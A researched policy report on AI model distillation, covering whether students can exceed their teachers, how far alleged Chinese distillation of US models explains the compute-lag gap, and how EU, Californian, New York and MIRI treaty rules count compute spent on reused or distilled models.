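The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. It adds that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), an early attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1, made the stronger claim that distilled models are always limited by their teacher's abilities.

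In practice, student models also learn from sources other than their teachers, and some become better than their teachers. A student that only imitated its teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher.

Ordinary training text is one such source. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a student with 8 billion parameters did 1.8% better on tests when it learned partly from a teacher with 3.8 billion, even though the student would have outperformed that teacher without its help. The student also became slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. A developer can therefore use an older model to help train a larger new one. Busbridge and colleagues also found that some students ended up with a lower loss than their teachers.

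Checking the teacher's answers gives the student information that the teacher didn't have. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 30% of attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one correct solution. If the developer compares the answers with a known result and keeps only the correct ones, the student trains on answers that are more accurate than the teacher's usual output. Each correct solution takes more than three attempts on average, so generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as it would if the developer kept every answer.

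DeepSeek used this method when it retrained R1's base model on correct solutions from an intermediate version. The retrained model solved 33.2% of hard programming problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.4% for the intermediate version. The two were nearly equal on medium-difficulty problems. Some of the gain may have come from other training examples, which included software engineering.

Even without known answers, a developer can use more compute to get better training examples, by sampling many solutions to each problem and keeping those that reach the most common answer. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, but 86.7% when its most common answer out of 64 is used. A student trained on the solutions that reach that answer could in principle exceed R1's single-attempt score. This works only on problems where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular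 wrong one.

The safety report's statement is consistent with all of this if "directly" means copying with nothing added. Read more broadly, it could mislead, because frontier developers can use their own models to write, check and select training data for the next ones, and this may well help them advance. How much the new models improve then depends on how much compute developers use for attempts and how reliably they can check the results. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

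## Does distillation explain how followers catch up with less compute?

Distillation probably explains part of it, but nobody has measured how much. Chinese developers trail the leading US models by about seven months on average, although some have less than a tenth of the compute. The lag itself explains much of that difference, because a follower can use newer methods and only has to match an older model, which the leader trained on a smaller compute budget than it has now. If the compute gap is tenfold, that leaves a factor of two or three to be explained by distillation and several other causes.

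### The lag and the compute gap

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have reached the same scores 4 to 14 months later. Epoch also finds a fairly constant lag for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

The gap has narrowed unevenly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the online companion to an October report by a US think tank, gives approximate values read from Epoch's chart: 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores five points lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The frontier has gained a little under one point a month since GPT-4, so five points is a little over five months of progress.

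A single number for how far followers lag leaves out differences between areas. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a model can catch up in coding and still be well behind in other areas. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum thread about a US government evaluation from May 2026, one commenter concludes that DeepSeek's model is well tuned for public benchmarks but weaker than GPT-5.5 on tests its developers couldn't see. The commenter also gives a less charitable reading, that US models do best on tests only the US government can run.

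Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best source on the compute gap. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It also estimates the compute used for two early reasoning models at 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. The gap between countries is smaller. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, puts the United States' share of the world's compute at about 74%.

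These figures could overstate the gap, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentions restricted Nvidia chips and distillation as possible reasons for Kimi K3's success.

### What the lag explains by itself

A follower seven months behind doesn't have to match the leader's newest model. It has to match an older one, which the leader trained when it had fewer chips, and better methods have since lowered the compute needed. A simple model combines these effects:

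G = s × (c × m)^t

G is the leader's compute today divided by the follower's. Each year, the leader's compute grows by a factor of c, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of m. The lag is t years. The remaining factor, s, is the saving that the follower must get from distillation or some other advantage of its own.

Suppose that G is 10, the lag is seven months, and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it does:

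| Yearly fall in compute needed (m) | Saving left to explain (s) | Lag without that saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 1.2-fold | 7.5 months |

The two lower rates come closer to measuring progress in training from scratch. The tenfold rate already includes gains from distillation, so the last row doesn't show that distillation is unimportant.

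This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that leaders and followers put similar shares of their compute into the models being compared and that followers adopt new methods quickly. It also assumes a tenfold gap, which is too low for the smallest companies. If MiniMax and Zhipu had equal budgets, each had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's. With a 20-fold gap, the saving left to explain is 4.7- to 5.9-fold at the two lower rates.

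### What US companies and agencies allege

Anthropic published the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made in breach of its terms of service, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It wrote that Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

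OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity by April, when the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That month the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic's count then rose sharply. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba and states that Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. This is the most specific public claim connecting queries to released models.

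The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the boldest claim about cause. Their 8 September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to obtain its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

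SCSP is more cautious than the agencies, although it too wants stronger protection for US models. It combines Anthropic's figures from February and June to get a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges attributed to four companies, but notes that these are one provider's allegations. It also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that the narrowing gap between Chinese and US models does not prove that distillation caused it.

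Nearly all of these figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. But Anthropic has the usage logs, and there is now some evidence from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

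### How China has replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy in Washington had already called the White House's accusation "pure slander". Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by mid-September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

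Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argues in the state-run Global Times that distillation is a standard technique across the industry and that the accusers want to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise attributes the White House memo to US unease about Chinese open models.

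Tian is right that distillation is common. Leading US developers use it to make their own smaller models. But these replies are about motives and legitimacy, and include no figures for how much output from American models went into Chinese training data. The accused companies have those figures, which could settle much of the dispute.

### From queries to tokens

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made the standard conversion in February in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150–400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The same assumption gives these totals for Anthropic's later figures, with MiniMax's from February for comparison:

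| Developer | Exchanges (millions) | Period | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 | May–July 2026 | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot AI | 23 | May–July 2026 | 230–580 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 | Up to February 2026 | 130–330 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 14 days in July 2026 | 120–300 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 4–10 billion |

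These amounts are small compared with a pretraining set. Even Alibaba's total is 4–10% of the 36 trillion tokens it used to pretrain Qwen3, and Moonshot's is under 2% of the 30.5 trillion used for Kimi K2.5.

These totals are very large compared with a typical post-training set. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Alibaba's total is 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's set. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 4.3 billion tokens, and the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in two weeks of July would contain 28 to 70 times as many. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February would contain 1.5–3.8 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption about tokens per exchange, or roughly 35–90% of R1's set, though Lambert dismissed them as barely an experiment.

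The assumed length of each exchange could easily be wrong. In MeriTalk's summary, US agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of interactions", which suggests about a thousand tokens per interaction. At that length, Alibaba's total would be about 150 billion tokens. If exchanges include the user's side, many tokens may also be duplicates, because coding tools usually resend the whole conversation with each new request.

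Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers and kept at least some of the results. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build software for training models, which could speed up their research without putting any of Claude's text into a model. Developers also normally discard many of the answers they collect. Judging by the counts, these companies had enough material to affect post-training substantially, but the counts don't measure how much any model improved.

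Traces in the models have the same limitation. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, and Epoch AI describes attempts to trace a model's ancestry from the words and phrases it tends to use. Judging by those, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

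### How large the saving could be

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case. The other evidence comes from OpenAI's small models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters.

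Neither comparison answers the question directly. A model with fewer parameters takes less compute to run, but its size doesn't show how much it took to train, and the "mini" models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Even so, "several-fold" is in the same range as the two- to threefold saving that the lag doesn't explain, or the five- to sixfold saving for the smallest companies. Distillation could therefore account for all of the remaining saving, but only if the other explanations contributed nothing, which is unlikely.

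### Why distillation may matter less

Models can learn well from a teacher's text alone, as R1's students did. Lambert and others object that followers get only text from closed models, not the teacher's probabilities. This makes each token less useful, but the objection isn't strong when a company can collect hundreds of billions of tokens.

A better argument, which Lambert makes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that developers use a teacher's answers mainly at the start of post-training, to show the model what good reasoning looks like. The answers are most useful in a new field where US models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. After that, the developer still has to filter data, build practice tasks and run large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. As the reinforcement learning grows, copied answers account for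 a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a follower may not need the newest Claude or GPT.

Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that starter examples are convenient but replaceable. (Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs.) A developer can instead train on its own model's correct solutions or pay experts to write solutions. US developers pay experts to do this on a large scale, and China has plenty of experts.

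By DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero took less than 4% of the GPU-hours used for V3. R1-Zero needed no starter examples and produced them for R1, so doing without a teacher took little extra compute in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It probably takes much more for long tasks with tools, because a weak model may never complete one and so never produce a solution to learn from. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted the abilities needed for such tasks.

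Chinese developers have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model keeps in memory about earlier text. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so the developer doesn't need to train a second model to predict the reward. Epoch AI doubts that such inventions favour followers overall, since DeepSeek published both and the leaders can use them too. The leaders also have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers.

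Followers benefit more clearly from knowing that something can be done. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team with only a high-level description of it built a similar program within seven months, using what Epoch estimates was about half the compute. The copy was not as good, scoring 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold's 90%. Epoch thinks such copying is too slow to cover a tenfold gap, because a follower has to work out the method and then train for perhaps three months while the leader moves on. But a follower seven months behind the leader would have time to do both.

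Tuning for benchmarks could explain some of the rest. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are. If so, the real compute saving is smaller than it looks from benchmark scores.

### Is there a controlled comparison?

The ideal experiment would apply the same reinforcement learning to two copies of one base model, only one of which had first been trained on a rival's outputs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment at frontier scale. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no figures for the gain, so outsiders can't convert it into an equivalent amount of compute.

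ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs poorly for the compute used to train it. Both points fit the view that distillation matters a lot.

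But this is one company, and it differs from the others in its staff, data and priorities. Epoch AI makes the same guess about xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a developer can get little from its compute for other reasons. The evidence for the ban also comes only from press reports.

Another test is whether followers can match models they couldn't query. Anthropic has never sold Claude Mythos to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Yet in September it warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports. Zhipu therefore probably didn't get that ability by copying Mythos. Similarly, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because K3 came out so soon afterwards.

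These cases show that followers can come close to a model without copying it, though they may have learned from its predecessors. Anthropic says a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied text contains little about either, because general reasoning carries over. If that is right, access to the publicly sold Opus models could have helped GLM-5.3. This carryover would also make the claim hard to test, since almost any improvement could have come from distillation.

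The White House memo from April predicted that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks, a claim that is easier to check. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.1. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 supports Lebovic.

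A better test may be under way. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results in October, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%. If distillation has been essential, Chinese models trained from late 2026 on should fall further behind than expected from their compute, especially at tasks where Claude was the best model to distill from. The result will be hard to interpret if the companies switch to distilling other US models or open ones.

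### What if the leaders stopped selling their strongest models?

In the simple model above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no help from distillation or any other special advantage would lag by 11 to 13 months at the two lower rates of progress. Ending all distillation would therefore add at most four to six months to today's seven-month lag. If distillation provides half of the unexplained saving on a logarithmic scale, ending it would add two or three months. After this one-time increase, the lag would stay about the same as long as the compute gap didn't change.

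Small companies would lose more. In the model, a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute lags by 14 to 17 months without any special saving. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu similarly thinks the loss of access would be a temporary setback that hurt independent developers most, while large technology companies could fall back on their own data.

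Withholding only the strongest models would have a smaller effect, because followers could still learn from the models that remained on sale and from open models, which can't be withdrawn once downloaded. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argues that capabilities built on distillation may prove fragile as detection improves. That seems more likely for a company's next model than for its existing ones, because better detection would not remove capabilities a model already has.

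Compute probably matters more for the forecast. If the compute gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold and followers kept their present saving, the lag would rise from 7 months to 12 or 13. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because US companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Lambert also expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than limits on distillation, which he considers almost impossible to enforce fully. In a September podcast, he and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, debated whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert stressed in his introduction, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), how uncertain both of them are about where AI is heading.

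Withholding models would also make the lag harder to measure, because public indexes can rank only models that outsiders can test. If the leaders kept their best models for internal use, a Chinese model could reach the top of the public ranking while the real gap grew. The leaders could use those models to speed up their own research, which Epoch thinks may widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same. But they would give up revenue that helps pay for their chips, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling access soon.

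## How do laws and proposed treaties count compute spent on existing models?

The EU, California and New York all count the compute behind weights that a developer reuses, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. In practice, a company can turn an existing model into a more capable one without taking on the duties of the original developer. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is stricter and would limit further training of existing models to a tenth of the compute it allows for new ones.

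A limit on marginal compute alone would miss most reuse. DeepSeek's distillation of an updated R1 into a student with 8 billion parameters took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A limit on cumulative compute would also cover small modifications to large models. Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes. If it had started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the result would have exceeded the threshold, and a small research team would have had the same duties as Meta.

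### What the EU counts

The AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what that total includes. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

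The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which it normally considers a model general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a text prompt. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions to the threshold in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

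Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer also has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The total for this threshold is broader:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety testing |
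| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any model whose weights the new one starts from or merges | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| | Training reward models |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but synthetic data will rarely push a model over the threshold. For example, generating 3.8 trillion tokens, the upper estimate for what Alibaba obtained from Claude, would take 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher model had 100 billion active parameters. The European Commission doesn't count compute used to generate public synthetic data, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing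 the data it generated.

Leaving out the teacher's training makes a bigger difference. For the 8-billion-parameter student of R1, the EU total would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10^24 for the whole chain. A teacher trained with a hundred times as much compute would still add to the EU total only the compute used to write its answers.

The guidelines are stricter about a company that keeps improving its own model. Everything the company does to the model after the main pretraining run counts as part of the same model, even after release. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, as their pretraining losses suggest, the three would legally be one model with one running total of compute, despite their different names.

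### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model doesn't automatically become its "provider", the Act's term for the company legally responsible for a model. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change that large to significantly alter the model's abilities or risks. It chose a relative limit because training on the same new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would be harder on people who modify large models.

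The new provider normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. The share was about 5% for R1, measured in chip-hours, and 1.3% for Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B. In its FAQ, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

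Sometimes the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it. The guidelines then give fallback limits:

| Original model | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose models | A third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback can be far stricter than the ordinary rule. The SEA-LION developers added 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The ordinary limit, a third of the original compute, would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had kept its token count secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same training would have made the SEA-LION developers a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to estimate the original compute, which for an open-weight model requires only a plausible token count.

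Composer 2's legal status may depend on an uncertain estimate of how much compute Cursor added. If Cursor added three times the 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP behind Kimi K2.5, it would be the provider of a model with a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold. But if Cursor's share of the total was only a quarter, it added about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly a third of the original, and the total would be 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. The guidelines require estimates to be accurate within 30%, which wouldn't settle a case this close.

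The rule also seems to leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so by the compute test it isn't the provider. The first company never passed the threshold and didn't make the change. On a plain reading, neither has to notify anyone. The Commission could still decide the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative.

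### Has the Commission changed its thresholds in 2026?

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by adopting a delegated act, a legal instrument for amending details of a law. It considered doing so as early as 2025, but there is no sign that it had done so by early December. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to contest the classification.

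An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but ranked work on the other criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those criteria matter most for a distilled model, whose compute may be low. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

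In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify how it takes effect, but it does not seem to have changed the compute figures. The Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback limit for modifying models with systemic risk would rise to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The ordinary one-third rule would stay the same.

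### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". So a model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model if its developer added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

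The law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The law's duties apply to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. This most naturally means that the company must have used that much compute itself. On that reading, a company that added 10^23 FLOP to a model that had taken 3 × 10^26 would have a frontier model but would not be a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier model includes the original run, so a regulator could argue that the compute from that run counts as the company's too. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

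An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate category for models made by fine-tuning a covered model with more than a set amount of compute, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no such category.

SB 53's definitions don't mention distillation or synthetic data either. But the legislature found that in future, models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that new legislation may then be necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

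New York's RAISE Act briefly covered distillation. As signed in December 2025, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, and to models distilled from them. *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes such distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities".

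Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that dropped the distillation clause. Most of the amendments brought the law into line with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to SB 53's. It likewise counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" and doesn't mention distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether it applies to them.

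The dropped clause would have had limited reach anyway, because the original law covered only developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. At $3 per GPU-hour, $5 million pays for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The law would have covered a large company distilling a substantial model, but not a start-up doing the same.

### MIRI's draft treaty

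Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. (Aaron Scher also made the 2025 estimate of catch-up progress.) They work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Their draft has three compute limits:

| Kind of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
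| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the relevant ban | Allowed with approval and monitoring |

To get approval, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and obtain written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

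The stricter limit on further training applies to every model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were available for download. Governments can't stop people from using those copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications. Compute already spent on a model doesn't count toward the limit, so a developer could use up to 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that had originally taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

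MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws can't answer this, since they predict loss instead of abilities and assume that methods stay the same. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them until a model exists, by which time it may be too late. MIRI also thinks existing models may be close to dangerous abilities, such as carrying out AI research on their own. To leave a margin for error, it set the limit below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, and even below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3.

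Part of that margin is for efficiency gains before the treaty takes effect; MIRI expected that to happen in one to two years. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years could match one that took 9 × 10^24 at the start. At tenfold a year, it could match one that took 10^26. Training a model like GPT-4 from scratch now probably takes around 10^24 FLOP, so the proposed ban would begin at about GPT-4's level. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, keeps the same limits.

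MIRI's plan would also slow efficiency gains after the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose models, as well as research on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body would test new models to check whether efficiency was still improving. Its director could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower for longer would require the United States and China to agree.

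The draft's main articles don't mention distillation. The compute used to train the student would count, whatever data it used, but the compute used to generate the teacher's text would not, because the limits apply only to processes that adjust a model's parameters. The technical body could close this gap by leaving distillation off the approved list, which covers methods of generating data. But this would work only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and useful distillation can take much less.

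### Could the limits be lower?

If efficiency keeps improving, governments could lower the limits, but at some point they could no longer enforce them. The treaty would require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that groups of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

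Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach MIRI's limits in these times:

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling R1 into an 8-billion-parameter student | 8.5 × 10^20 | 15 hours |
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Ban on new models | 10^24 | 2 years |

An unmonitored group of chips this small would take two years to break the ban on new models, and few people would hide a training run for that long. The ban on further training is much easier to break. The same chips could do it in two and a half months, although the largest models might not fit in their memory. If a dangerous model ever took only 10^20 FLOP to train, these chips could train it in under two hours, and no limit on training compute would help.

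The draft allows lowering the limit on unmonitored groups of chips to eight H100s, but that would only double training times and would make the chips harder to find. The treaty would then have to rely more on its research restrictions and on whistleblowers. MIRI sees this as a reason to agree on a treaty soon, before better methods make dangerous training possible on small groups of chips.

### One model under all the rules

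Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. It then uses the fine-tuned model to teach a student model, which starts from random weights and takes 10^24 FLOP to train.

In the EU, the original model's developer has the full safety duties because training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. Open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The second company isn't the provider of the fine-tuned model, because its fine-tuning used only 0.33% as much compute as the original training. The one-third threshold is 100 times higher than that, and the fallback limit is 33 times higher.

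The developer that trains the student is its provider. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and generates 100 billion tokens of private training data, the student's total compute is 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. At that total, the student is a general-purpose model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it is nearly as capable as its teacher. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

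California's and New York's laws cover none of the three models, because all of them are below 10^26 FLOP. New York's original law wouldn't have covered the student either, since its teacher isn't a frontier model. If the original model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, its developer would be covered. The second company probably still wouldn't be, because its own training would come to only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

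Under MIRI's draft, training the original model after the treaty took effect would use 30 times the limit. If the model already existed, people could keep using it. The fine-tuning and the student would each be exactly at their limits, so both would be legal with approval, but any more training would be banned.

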